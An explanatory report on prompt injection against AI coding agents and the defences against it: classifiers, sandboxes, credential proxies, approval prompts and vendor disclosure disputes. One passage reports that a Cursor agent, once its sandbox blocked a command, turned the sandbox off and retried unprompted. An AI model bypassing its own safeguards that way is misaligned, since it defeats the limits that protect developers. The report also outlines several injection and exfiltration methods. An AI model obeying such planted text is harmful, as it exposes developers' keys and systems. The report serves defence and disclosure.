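A filter is usually a classifier, a model trained to distinguish likely attacks from harmless text. The harness sends each web page or command output to the classifier before the agent's main model receives it. If the classifier detects an attack, the harness can withhold the text, add a warning or stop the task. Microsoft's Prompt Shields is one such filter.

The filter has to check all text that enters the agent's context. Some filters check only the user's request, but in an indirect injection that request is harmless. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *SKILLSHIELD* that protecting an agent from hostile repository files or tool output requires filtering those too. Each check takes time and computing power, and an agent may read hundreds of texts during one task.

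Added safeguards don't always make a large difference. In the screen-operation test of Opus 4.6, they only reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6 to 57.1 per cent, according to VentureBeat.

False alarms are a problem because attacks are rare. With one hidden attack in 3.3 million GitHub items, a filter that wrongly flagged one harmless item in 1,000 would produce about 3,300 false alarms for every attack. An agent that stopped at every alarm would irritate its users, who might turn the filter off. Adding a warning to the text instead interrupts less work, but the main model still has to decide whether to obey any instructions in the text.

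Attacks that resemble ordinary work are also hard to filter. A false error report in Sentry recommends a command under a heading like "Resolution", just as a genuine one does. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the package in the command is safe, which the wording alone may not reveal.

### Removing text that people can't see

A harness can also use fixed rules to delete hidden text, such as HTML comments and unusual invisible characters, before the model reads it. This doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack, and it would have removed the hidden comment in the Azure DevOps attack.

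Removing hidden text also discards useful material. Projects put instructions for contributors in HTML comments, and some agents use hidden notes to coordinate their work. Deleting every zero-width character would damage some emoji and Persian text. An agent editing a document needs the original file, because if the harness gives it a cleaned copy, saving that copy deletes all the comments. A harness could avoid this by cleaning only issues and web pages, but an attacker could then hide instructions in a file.

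Text in tiny type or in the same colour as the page is harder to remove, because it uses ordinary characters. The harness has to determine how the page would look, which can vary between websites or between GitHub's light and dark themes.

Removing hidden text doesn't stop attacks that use visible text, such as the false Sentry reports. Attackers whose hidden comments stop working can put the same request in visible text, where a person might notice it.

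### Telling the agent to be careful

Developers can add security rules to an agent's instructions without retraining the model or buying a filter. Zhu and colleagues tested Codex in poisoned repositories under three conditions: no added instructions, ordinary productivity skills, and the same skills with security rules. Among other things, the rules barred the agent from running unverified code and required it to ask before making network requests.

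Agents given the security rules warned the developer more often, but the researchers found no clear fall in successful attacks. They explain that the warning often came too late because Codex can react only between tool calls. If Codex runs a project's tests without inspecting them first, the harmful code can send the data to the attacker before Codex receives any output, even if Codex then recognises the attack and reports it accurately.

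The rules are also hard to apply at the right moment. A model may not treat a project's own tests as unverified code. It may also fail to flag a network request made inside the tests, because the visible command is only to run them. In half of the runs, the researchers put the harmful script in a separate file, so reading the test file would have shown only that it started another script.

With 640 runs planned per condition, the experiment could have missed a reduction of a few percentage points. A rule requiring the agent to inspect build and test files before running anything might work better. But it would slow the agent, which would still have to recognise harmful code.

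#### SkillShield

SkillShield, published by Wu and colleagues in August 2026, uses more specific rules. It draws on known attacks to write a security skill, a document describing what dangerous requests look like and when to refuse them. The harness puts the whole document in the system instructions at the start, because a malicious request might otherwise keep the model from loading it.

The researchers tested the skills on six models with RedCode, a benchmark of harmful requests to coding agents. The table gives the share of harmful execution requests that succeeded.

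| Defence | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 67.4% |
| One skill covering all types of attack | 43.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier | 42.7% |
| A skill for a group of related attacks | 36.2% |
| A skill for one known type of attack | 14.5% |

The general skill did about as well as the classifier without requiring a second model. Narrower skills worked better because they covered fewer attacks in the same amount of space and could include more detail. But a developer whose agent reads arbitrary web pages rarely knows which type of attack to expect, so the general skill's 43.6 per cent is the more relevant result.

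Given 731 descriptions of ordinary programming tasks, the agents refused an average of 0.14 per cent on safety grounds. Wu and colleagues didn't measure how many of the tasks the agents completed.

These results don't show whether SkillShield stops indirect injections. The researchers sent the harmful requests as a user would, and they make no separate claim about instructions planted in project files. Getting a model to refuse an openly harmful request is probably easier than teaching it to doubt a plausible installation note. The protection against harmful commands also weakened when the researchers asked the model to play a character, and nobody tested it against requests written to evade its exact rules.

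### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A defence can look strong because the attacks in its test are weak. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. They used attacks adapted to each defence. Against most of the twelve, the attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, although most of the original studies had reported rates close to zero.

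The defences included special training, filters and carefully worded prompts, so the result applies to every approach in this section. It doesn't show that current commercial models are equally weak. The researchers could study each defence and make many attempts, whereas someone who posts a single GitHub issue may get only one attempt. But a reported success rate near zero means little unless the testers also tried to defeat that defence specifically.

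### What a low success rate is worth

Even imperfect resistance makes attacks harder. If the Gray Swan rates applied, an attacker making 15 attempts against each target would need about five targets for one expected success against GPT-5.6 Sol and 50 against Claude Opus 5. In a public project, every failed attempt can also leave an odd issue or comment that alerts the maintainers. Some attackers would give up or switch to ordinary malware.

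Attackers who can practise in private face less of the extra difficulty. They can install the same agent, build a test project and revise their text until it works, then post it. The vendor might notice someone sending it thousands of injections, but the intended victim would see only the final version.

An average success rate can hide large differences between scenarios. On the earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7 per cent of cases with one attempt and 63 per cent with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, the rate after 100 would have been above 99 per cent. Some scenarios were evidently much harder to attack than others, so users didn't all face the average risk, and an attacker could look for the weaker cases.

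The vendors don't claim to have solved the problem. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* calls prompt injection "far from a solved problem", and The Decoder reports that OpenAI has acknowledged it may never be fully solved. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes even a 1 per cent success rate for an adaptive attacker as a "meaningful risk".

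For a developer, the consequences of that 1 per cent depend on what the agent can access. Even if a model nearly always ignores injected instructions, it still has its usual permissions when it follows one, unless something outside the model limits them.

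## Can permissions and sandboxes keep the secrets out of reach?

An agent that obeys a planted instruction still has to read the secret and send it out, and software outside the model can block both steps. Approval prompts work only if a person notices something wrong. Operating system limits apply whatever the model decides. By default, however, the sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex let commands read most credential files and rely on the network limit to stop the contents from leaving. It is safest never to put the secret on the agent's machine, although the agent may still be able to use it.

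### What an approval prompt shows

Before the agent runs a command or changes a file, the harness pauses and shows the developer the command or the file's name. The developer can approve the action once, approve it for the future as well, or refuse. This helps when the command is visibly odd, such as one that starts a job in an unrelated project during a code review.

The text of a command may not show what it will do. In 0DIN's test of Claude Code, an ordinary setup command ran text fetched from the internet. In the GhostApproval attack, the approval prompt named the wrong file.

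A familiar command can also become dangerous if an earlier step changes the environment it runs in. Docker, in a series about coding agent failures, describes a flaw in Cursor that let an approved command run an attacker's code this way. The security firm Pillar Security disclosed the flaw in January 2026, and Cursor has since patched it. The text of the command was accurate and harmless, so a developer could have spotted the problem only by remembering what the agent had done earlier.

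In Manual mode, Anthropic's Claude Code prompts the developer about any command it can't fully analyse, even if the developer has already approved part of it. This flags convoluted commands, but not a simple one that starts a harmful script.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for the habit of clicking through prompts without reading them, and NVIDIA also warns about it. Neither company has published figures on how often developers do this. In the permission files that UpGuard collected, many developers had permanently turned off the approval prompt for powerful commands, which is indirect evidence of the problem.

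The best-known figure comes from Anthropic, which reported 84 per cent fewer permission prompts in its internal use when it introduced Claude Code's sandbox in October 2025. At that rate, a developer who used to see 50 prompts a day would see eight. Fewer prompts should leave more attention for each one, but the figure doesn't show how carefully anyone read the remaining prompts or whether they stopped an attack.

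NVIDIA recommends that developers approve each exception to a sandbox's limits separately, because a permission granted once and reused many times "is not an adequate control". This is practical only if the sandbox lets the agent run most commands without asking.

A second model can also answer approval prompts. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a reviewer for Codex that checks for data theft, credential searches, destructive actions and lasting changes that weaken security. It reviews only actions that would otherwise need the developer's approval, and if the review fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run. The reviewer doesn't get tired, but an attacker can try to deceive it too.

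### How a sandbox stops a theft

Suppose planted text leads an agent to run a command that reads a private key and sends it to the attacker. Claude Code's sandbox, if the developer has turned it on, can block the attack at two points.

1. The harness asks the operating system to start the command with restrictions. Claude Code uses a built-in feature called Seatbelt on macOS and a program called bubblewrap on Linux. Any program that the command starts inherits the same restrictions.
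2. The command tries to open the key. The operating system checks whether the sandbox allows it to read that file, and returns an error if not.
3. If the command has managed to read the key, it tries to send it. It has no direct connection to the internet and can reach only a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes traffic on.
4. The proxy checks the name of the requested site against a list. It connects to approved sites and asks the developer about new ones. In auto mode, according to Anthropic, a classifier reviews the sites a command needs.

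Steps 2 and 3 don't depend on the model's reasoning, or on whether the command came from a planted sentence or from malware in a package.

Anthropic argues that the file and network limits each fail without the other. With only a file limit, the agent can send out anything it is still allowed to read. With only a network limit, it can change a file that later runs outside the sandbox, such as the shell startup file that runs whenever the developer opens a terminal. The attacker's code then runs with the developer's normal network access.

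### Credential folders are readable by default

Anthropic's announcement stated that a compromised Claude Code could not steal SSH keys. By default, that protection depends only on the network limit, because the sandbox lets commands read almost the whole computer, including the SSH folder and the AWS credentials file. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the sandbox's default file restrictions only prevent commands from changing files outside the project.

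Developers can close this gap by blocking the home directory and then allowing the project folder again. They can also list a file in Claude Code's ordinary rules against reading. Claude Code combines those rules with the sandbox's own, so a single rule keeps both the built-in file tool and any sandboxed command from reading the file. Arrange Act Assert, a programming blog, describes a newer setting that blocks access to named credential files and removes sensitive environment variables before each command runs.

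Many programs keep their settings and downloaded packages in the home directory, so blocking it may cause a build to fail until the developer has found and allowed each folder the build needs.

Anthropic notes that the sandbox also doesn't cover built-in tools, MCP servers or hooks (commands that run automatically at certain points in a session). An MCP server with access to a company's wiki therefore keeps that access. To put everything behind the same limits, a developer has to run all of Claude Code inside a sandbox or container (an isolated environment with its own files).

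Two of Claude Code's defaults can remove the sandbox's protection. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a Linux component is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands unsandboxed. If the sandbox blocks a command, the model may try to rerun it outside the sandbox, which brings back the approval prompt when the developer wants the task to continue. Organisations can disable both defaults.

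### The exit through an approved site

Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that including a broad domain such as github.com in a list of approved sites can leave a way to send data out. Developers often need GitHub to download code, but anyone can open an account there. A command could upload a secret to the attacker's own repository, and the proxy would detect only a connection to an approved site. Thefts from Antigravity and Anthropic's pipeline also went through approved sites.

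The proxy also relies on the site name that the program gives it and doesn't decrypt the connection, so it can't verify where the data goes. An organisation can install its own proxy to decrypt and inspect the traffic, but someone still has to write rules that distinguish the company's repositories from a stranger's.

Shortening the list of allowed domains helps more than using a more sophisticated proxy. A task that needs packages from one registry doesn't need access to GitHub, and many tasks need no network access once the packages are installed.

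### How Codex's sandbox differs

The two sandboxes compare as follows when the developer uses them without changing other settings.

| | Claude Code's sandbox | Codex's sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | No | Yes |
| Reading credential folders | Allowed | Allowed |
| Changing files | In the project folder and a temporary folder | In the project folder and temporary folders, except for some protected folders |
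| Connecting to a new site | Needs approval for that site | Needs approval, because the network is off |
| After the developer turns on the network | Still limited to approved sites | Any site, unless the developer also turns on a network policy |

The protected folders hold Git's data and Codex's settings. An agent following injected instructions can't rewrite them from inside the sandbox, which blocks one way for an attack to continue after the session ends. NVIDIA considers this protection essential and recommends blocking changes to agents' configuration files wherever they are.

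Developers who only want to install a package can easily overlook the risk in the last row. In Codex, turning on the network gives commands unrestricted access. A separate feature, off by default, limits them to listed sites.

Sandboxes themselves have also had exploitable flaws. *Docker Sandboxes Docker Sandboxes*, from stack.watch, lists 12 in that product between June and mid-November 2026.

### Moving the agent away from the secrets

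A developer can run the agent somewhere without personal files instead of relying on read rules. Anthropic recommends virtual machines for running scripts, especially when the agent interacts with outside web services. A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer, so its SSH folder is empty unless somebody puts a key there.

People often put keys inside a virtual machine because the tools there need to log in. Sharing the whole home directory with the machine, or copying in a .env file, also puts secrets within the agent's reach. OpenAI similarly warns that if Codex runs in a container without its own sandbox, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's login.

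OpenAI's cloud version of Codex makes any secrets the developer has configured available only during a setup phase, which has network access and installs the project's dependencies. The service removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline unless the developer allows otherwise. This suits secrets needed only for installation, such as a password for a private package registry, but it doesn't help if the tests need credentials for a live database.

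### Short-lived and narrow tokens

If the agent must have a token, the developer can limit what the token permits and how long it lasts. Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University gathered useful evidence on both limits by publishing 300 Docker images (packaged copies of software) with working keys inside for thieves to find, according to Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026).

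In the first round of 100 images, somebody used more than half of the AWS keys within a minute and all of them within 15 minutes. Tokens that expired after an hour would not have prevented this. Thieves tested the OpenAI keys soon after publication, then left them alone for weeks. They emptied an account about a month after the last image appeared, which short-lived keys would have prevented.

Narrow permissions worked better still. In the second round, some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys had restricted permissions, and nobody used those keys to run a model. The thieves apparently checked what each key allowed and skipped the restricted ones.

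These were bots collecting keys from public images, not attackers who had steered a coding agent. An attacker targeting a particular company might use a token that a bot would ignore, such as a read-only token for one private repository.

### A proxy that adds the credential

The agent can also use a service without having the credential. The credential is kept outside the boundary around the agent, where a proxy adds it to the agent's requests. Anthropic recommends this setup for deployments that need extra security.

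Claude Code's cloud version works this way with GitHub. Git inside the virtual machine logs in to Anthropic's proxy with a temporary credential valid only for that session. The proxy checks the credential and the request, attaches the developer's real GitHub token and sends the request to GitHub. An attacker who copied everything in the virtual machine would get only the temporary credential.

The proxy can also restrict what the agent does. In October 2025, Anthropic gave the example of a proxy that accepted changes only to the branch (the separate line of development) set for the session. The November 2026 documentation is looser: the proxy rejects branch deletions, but GitHub's protection rules for the repository determine which branches the session may change. The agent can bypass those rules if the developer's account can.

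Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a similar arrangement for Docker Sandboxes, which runs agents in small virtual machines on the developer's computer. The agent has a meaningless placeholder instead of an API key. When it contacts a service such as Anthropic or GitHub, the proxy on the host computer replaces the placeholder with the real key. For SSH, programs in the sandbox can request signatures made with the private key but can't copy the key itself.

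This prevents an attacker from stealing the key for later use, but an agent following injected instructions can still make any request that the proxy permits. A secret can also come back in a service's reply, for example in an error message that repeats the request. For some secrets, Docker searches the replies and masks any matches, but it warns that a service could alter a secret so that the search misses it.

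#### When the proxy sends the key to the wrong place

Docker Sandboxes had a flaw in which such a proxy didn't check where it was sending the key. The flaw involved kits, which are packages that add an agent or other tools to the sandbox. A third-party kit lists the services it needs and the addresses that should receive their credentials, and the developer approves the list.

According to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, Docker recorded the approved addresses, but on later runs it checked only that the developer had approved the service. If an update to the kit replaced Anthropic's address with an attacker's, the proxy would add the real Anthropic key and send it there without asking again. The log would show an ordinary permitted connection and no sign that it had carried a key.

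The proxy had become a confused deputy. It held a key that the kit's author was not entitled to, and the author could redirect the proxy by changing an address. This required neither a sandbox escape nor a model that followed hidden instructions.

Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found the flaw and demonstrated it with a test Anthropic key. According to PCQuest, it affected 13 services, and the published findings don't confirm widespread exploitation. An attacker needed control of a kit the developer had already approved, which makes this a supply-chain attack, like the theft through Nx. Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026. Its documentation now says that the proxy sends a key only to approved addresses, and that a kit must request approval for any others.

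Daytona (2026), a sandbox provider, reported in April that requests coming into a sandbox could also carry a credential with all the permissions of the account that had launched the sandbox. Daytona's proxy now removes the credential before the request gets there. As in Docker's case, a theft would have looked like ordinary activity in the logs.

### Planning before reading

Some researchers have tried to keep untrusted text from influencing an agent's decisions, instead of limiting the effects of those decisions. The best-known system is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It divides the work between two models and an ordinary program.

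In one of the paper's examples, the user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The first model sees only this request. It writes a short program that finds the meeting notes, has the second model extract Bob's address and the document's name from them, and sends the document. The second model reads the notes but can't use any tools. A sentence hidden in the notes therefore can't add a step to the program.

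Injected text could still change the details, for example by replacing Bob's address with the attacker's. CaMeL's interpreter, which runs the program, therefore labels every value with its source and the people who may see it. Before each tool call, it checks these labels against a security policy. If the address came from notes that an outsider could edit, or its owner isn't allowed to see the document, the policy can block the email. Debenedetti and colleagues call the labels capabilities, the term Hardy used for his remedy. The labels serve a similar purpose by attaching authority to a particular piece of data.

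On the AgentDojo benchmark, which consists mostly of office tasks such as email, banking and travel, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. The guarantees cover tool calls and the movement of data, so text in the notes could still make the assistant give a false summary. They also depend on how well somebody writes the policies for each tool.

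A second paper from 2025, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, sets out six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with serious consequences. In the strictest design, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. In another, the model plans its tool calls in advance and cannot change the plan after it starts reading. The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, and they recommend building narrower agents.

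#### Why shell work fits badly

A coding agent chooses each step based on the result of the previous one, so it can't plan a bug fix in advance. If the planning model reads an error message, an attacker can influence the plan through that message. If the model receives only a few checked details, such as a file name and line number, it may not have enough information to fix the bug.

Labels are also hard to preserve across shell commands. CaMeL can track a value through its own small programming language because the interpreter handles every step. But a shell command may start a compiler that reads hundreds of files and writes new ones, and the labels are lost unless the operating system tracks every file. A cautious system could treat everything the compiler produces as untrusted, but the policy would soon block most of the task.

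A policy for the shell is also hard to write because it would have to predict what each command does, whereas a policy for an email tool can check the recipient.

Some of a coding agent's tasks do suit these designs, such as labeling issues in a pipeline that separates reading from writing, or reading web pages. For most pages that Claude Code fetches, a separate model reads the page and gives the main model an answer instead of the original text. This removes much of what an attacker wrote, but the answer is still free text and could repeat a harmful instruction as advice. CaMeL avoids this by keeping the extracted text away from the model that plans.

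### A set-up for an unfamiliar repository

Suppose a developer wants an agent to examine a public library they have never used, run its tests and fix a bug. The following arrangement assumes that the repository contains malicious instructions and that the model will obey them.

The developer creates a new virtual machine, without any folders from their own computer, and downloads the repository into it. They read the project's instruction files and agent settings, then move them out of the repository. They install the dependencies while the machine has internet access but no secrets, so a malicious installation script has nothing to steal. Then they block all network access except through a proxy to the model's vendor, and start the agent with auto-approve on. When it finishes, they copy out only the changed source files and read the changes before running them anywhere else.

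| Limit | Risk it removes | Work it hinders |
|---|---|---|
| A new virtual machine, deleted afterwards | Theft of SSH keys, browser sessions and other personal files; changed settings that persist | Preparing the machine takes time, and the developer's usual tools are missing |
| No instruction files or agent settings from the project | Instructions and start-up commands that the harness would load automatically | The agent doesn't know the project's conventions |
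| Network closed after installation | Sending data to the attacker and downloading more malware | The agent can't look up documentation or add a package |
| Model key held by a proxy that sends it only to the vendor | Theft of the key | The proxy needs configuring, and some login methods may not work with it |
| No GitHub token | Changes to the developer's other projects | The agent can't publish its fix or fetch private code |
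| Invented values in the .env file | Theft of real passwords and keys | Tests that use a real service fail |
| Review before the code leaves the machine | Harmful code that would run later with better access | The developer has to read every change |

The connection to the model is the only one left open. Hostile code could use it to run up charges, so the key should have a spending limit. The proxy should also replace any key that a program supplies. Otherwise the code could use the attacker's key to send data to the attacker's account with the same vendor, just as it could use an approved GitHub address to reach the attacker's repository.

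Auto-approve is reasonable here because the machine holds nothing worth stealing and will soon be gone. The developer does one long review at the end instead of approving dozens of small actions. That review is the weakest part of the arrangement because no technical limit enforces it and a hidden change can be hard to spot. The Ghostcommit attack got a secret out by hiding it in a list of numbers that a reviewer might have skipped. If the .env file held only fake values, such a list would not expose any real credentials.

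If the task needs more access, the developer can add one thing at a time. To install another package, they can stop the agent, open the connection to the package registry, install the package themselves and close the connection. If a test needs a database, they can create a temporary one with made-up records inside the virtual machine. To publish the fix, they can read it and then push it with Git from their own computer, so the GitHub token never has to be in the agent's virtual machine.

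## Who should close the gap, the vendor or the developer?

The set-up for an unfamiliar repository leaves nearly all the protective work to the developer. Some vendors think the developer should do it, and when researchers report flaws, they reply that a developer who trusts a project or a server accepts what comes from it. The researchers answer that the developer has no real choice. The vendors' argument is strong for code that a developer decides to run, but weaker for a file that the developer only wants to read.

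### What a click on "Trust" covers

Code editors and coding agents often prompt the developer to confirm that they trust a project folder before enabling full functionality there. Microsoft calls this prompt Workspace Trust in its editor, VS Code.

A project's build files and tests are programs, and running them is a risk with or without an agent. No product can reliably tell a harmful program from a useful one, and a product that refused to run unfamiliar code would be useless for programming. Vendors therefore have to limit their responsibility at some point, and the prompt sets that limit while the developer can still decline. Otherwise every malicious project would count as a flaw in the product that opened it. OpenAI used similar reasoning in its reply to NVIDIA about the planted AGENTS.md file.

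Gal Weizman of Forever Security told Help Net Security that an agent is unusable in a project the developer hasn't trusted, so everyone clicks "Trust". In his view, the trust prompt "provides zero protection to the user". He gives no figures, but developers often open an unfamiliar project in an agent to find out what it contains, and they have to vouch for it first.

The contents of a trusted folder can also change. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* describes a developer who switches a project to a stranger's pull request and opens Claude Code to review it. The agent runs commands that send out secrets before the developer has asked it anything.

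Developers can "pin" a plugin, an add-on for an agent, to a version that someone has reviewed, but they may still receive a different one. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), researchers at AIR found that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all failed to check that the version they had fetched was the pinned one. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so a harmful replacement could arrive without any action by the developer. The attacker needed control of the plugin's repository. GitHub's rules block the technique that worked on Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, but some other hosts allow it. Anthropic and OpenAI fixed the flaw. By 18 September Microsoft had not, and Google was retiring Gemini CLI instead of repairing it.

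Consent also requires an accurate approval dialog. Oasis Security's *Envade* describes a dialog in which VS Code asked developers to approve a new MCP server. The dialog showed five settings, but VS Code saved up to five more without showing them, and an attacker could use those hidden settings to run code. Oasis Security reports that the flaw received a CVE number and advises updating VS Code to version 1.119.1 or later.

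### The browsers built into five assistants

Several coding assistants include a browser so the model can preview a local project or read a web page. An ordinary browser treats every page as hostile. A page can't run commands on the computer, a local file can't read the user's other files, and only the browser controls the address bar. Forever Security tested whether five vendors had weakened these rules when they adapted their browsers for AI, and found that one rule failed in each product.

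| Product | What a page or local file could do | Vendor's response | On 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Get the agent to run a command after one press of Enter | Fixed it within three weeks but never replied | Fixed |
| GitHub Copilot | Show a false address above a fake sign-in form | Fixed it before Forever had filed a report | Fixed |
| Claude Desktop | Read files across the disk | Declined Forever's report but accepted another company's | Fixed |
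| VS Code | Read files across the disk | Declined the report | Open |
| Codex | Read files across the disk | Had not replied to the report of 27 July | Open |

For the file-reading attack, the researchers built a project that looked like a dull financial report. The developer asked the assistant to set it up as the README described. The assistant offered a link to an HTML file in the project, and the developer clicked it. Without any visible sign, the page collected SSH keys, .env files and npm tokens from the disk and sent them out. Claude Desktop and VS Code tried to confine a local page to its project folder, but that restriction did not cover everything the page could start. Codex had no such restriction.

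Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports because the developer would already have trusted the project. In their defence, a trusted project's build script could read the same files if the developer ran the build. But someone who opens a report to read it has not decided to run anything, and an ordinary browser would have kept the page from reading the SSH folder. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (Trail of Bits, January 2026) traced similar flaws in browsers with AI agents to poor isolation, and noted that web security specialists had spent years building defences against such attacks.

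Anthropic's handling of two reports weakens its argument. It declined one that Forever filed on 23 July but accepted one that Noma Security filed the next day. Noma's report was probably about SneakPeek, a flaw described in Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets*. When a developer asked Claude to review a poisoned HTML file, the preview pane opened it and ran its code without further permission. The developer didn't have to click a link, which might explain why Anthropic treated the reports differently, but Help Net Security gives no reason.

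Anthropic rated SneakPeek 8.7 out of 10 and closed the direct way of reading files. Noma then found another way, which Anthropic also closed. *SneakPeek* (Blanco, 2026) dates the first report to 4 July and the final fix to 17 August, so the report of 24 July may have concerned the second route. Anthropic could stop a preview from reading the disk without making hostile code safe in general.

In Cursor, the developer did approve a command. The researchers' page displayed a button labelled "Start setup" and contained a hidden command, which the agent asked to run. When the sandbox blocked the command, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although the page had not told it to. The attack didn't work every time. Cursor patched the flaw, although it could have argued that the developer had pressed Enter.

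Developers can do little about a browser built into their code editor. In October 2025, OX Security counted 94 known vulnerabilities in the outdated browser engines inside the code editors Cursor and Windsurf, and warned that users had no direct way to fix them. For the two products still vulnerable in October 2026, Weizman advised teams to list every project that each machine trusted and inspect the HTML files in them. This would be slow for a large company, which would have to repeat the work as the projects changed.

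#### Approval without the user

A dispute in November 2026 concerned Claude Dispatch, which passes tasks to Anthropic's desktop app. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) reports that a browser extension could use Dispatch to request an action and then approve the resulting prompt in the user's place. Lyons, in *Anthropic won't fix a Claude Dispatch flaw*, adds that the code could run on a different computer signed in to the same account, and that Anthropic had known about the flaw since May but had not fixed it.

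People generally expect a browser extension to affect their browser, not to control a second machine, though Anthropic could fairly point out that the user had installed the extension. Duggan (2026), in *Forever Security Showed a Browser Extension Could Use Claude Dispatch*, reported on 6 November that Anthropic was retiring Dispatch, and advised users to turn it off until the company confirmed the retirement.

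### OpenCode and the malicious server

The second October case involved a trusted server rather than a trusted folder. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026) describes how a remote MCP server could run code on the computer of a developer using OpenCode, the open-source agent that Zhu and colleagues tested.

When a developer signed in to such a server, the server supplied the address of the sign-in page. On Windows, including Linux running inside Windows, OpenCode passed this address through a shell to open it in a browser. A malicious server could put a command in the address, and the shell would run it with the developer's permissions, without any involvement from the model. The developer had to start the sign-in; having the server in the settings was not enough.

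Pillar Security reported the flaw on 29 August. Anomaly, which makes OpenCode, fixed it on 28 September in version 1.18.33. The company described the change as a reorganisation of the code that opens the browser and published no security notice. Pillar asked it to reconsider, but Anomaly replied that a malicious MCP server was outside its threat model, the list of dangers a product is meant to withstand. Its security policy places servers the user has configured "outside our trust boundary".

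There is a reasonable argument for this policy. The developer chose the server, Anomaly can't vet every server, and a malicious one could do harm even through a flawless program, for instance by sending the agent false results. But connecting to a service normally lets it answer requests, not run commands on the customer's computer. An attacker can also take over a server that was safe when the developer added it. And signing in didn't require a shell, since OpenCode opened the same page without one on macOS and ordinary Linux.

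Other makers have treated the same kind of flaw as theirs to fix. NVD's *CVE-2025-58062 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes one in a different MCP program. Exploiting it also required the user to connect to an attacker's server. Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* reports that Google and the maker of an application called Cherry Studio promptly fixed related flaws in Gemini CLI and Cherry Studio.

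The faulty code was in a widely used library that opens browsers. According to Obsidian Security, the library has a warning on its page that programmers should clean untrusted input before passing it on. Someone had reported the danger on Windows in 2023, and a later version of the library removed it, but OpenCode still used an older version. The library's maintainers could blame OpenCode's makers, who could in turn blame the server's operator. Only the developer signing in had no way to see the problem.

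Pillar proposed a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, which seems high because the usual formula gives that score to attacks that need no action from the victim. The number of people at risk is unclear. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026) cites Anomaly's chief executive as claiming about 13 million monthly users, but only those who signed in to a remote server on Windows could be affected.

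### What a CVE and an advisory do

An advisory is a notice, normally from the vendor, that describes a flaw and lists the affected versions and the fixed one. A CVE number identifies the flaw consistently across products and databases. Companies run scanners that check their installed software against these records, and programmers receive similar alerts about the libraries they use.

Without either, scanners and alerts will miss vulnerable versions of OpenCode, Pillar's researchers warn in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026). This matters most to people who don't update automatically, such as companies that test each release first. They may well postpone an update whose notes mention only reorganised code. Even if the vendor keeps quiet, attackers can still find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions, because OpenCode is open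 source.

A vulnerability record can be useful even when users have no update to install. Rapid7 reproduces the record for a flaw in Cursor's cloud agent that Cursor fixed on its own servers on 31 March 2026. It lists what an attacker could have reached, including credentials and GitHub tokens, so customers who used the service before that date can decide whether to replace theirs.

Anomaly issued several advisories for OpenCode in 2026, so its silence here seems to follow from its view of malicious servers. An earlier case, in which an OpenCode flaw let any website run code on a user's computer, went differently. Security.NL's *Lek in OpenCode laat websites willekeurige code op systeem gebruikers uitvoeren* reports that the flaw had a CVE number, though OpenCode did not seem to mention it anywhere. The researcher Vladimir Panteleev accused the project of patching it quietly.

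A vendor that believes a flaw is the developer's responsibility can still publish the information the developer needs to act on it. The three vendors in Guan's case did not publish it.

### Paying for one bypass at a time

Anthropic paid Elad Meged for each way he found to take secrets from its pipeline. He told Help Net Security that Anthropic was right to pay, had treated him well and had not been careless with its patches. But he objects that a bounty covers one specific bug, so after paying and patching, the vendor can regard the matter as closed even if the next bug comes from the same design.

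According to Meged, the shared fault is that a harness classifies an action as safe once, and later stages rely on that classification without checking whether it still holds. He wants each stage to check again before it uses what an earlier one produced. Because he saw this pattern at all three vendors he tested, he doubts that one company's security team can fix it alone. He preferred Google's description of its fix as an "Update to the Trust Model" because it presented the problem as a design problem.

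The vendors' practice has advantages. A patch for one bug can protect users within days, while a redesign may take months and break existing workflows, as Google warned its own update might. Bounties also give researchers a reason to keep looking for flaws. Classifying a flaw as structural doesn't guarantee that a vendor will fix it, since Google later left the plugin flaw in Gemini CLI unrepaired.

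Still, SneakPeek shows the weakness of patching one route at a time, and separate vulnerability records can obscure a cause that many products share. Tom's Hardware reports that OX Security found that the official software kits for building on MCP can pass a user's input into a command without cleaning it. Programs built with the kits inherit this behavior by default. The research led to at least ten CVEs rated high or critical, and the makers of products such as LiteLLM and Bisheng issued their own patches. Changing the kits would protect later products without anyone first having to find a bug in each one.

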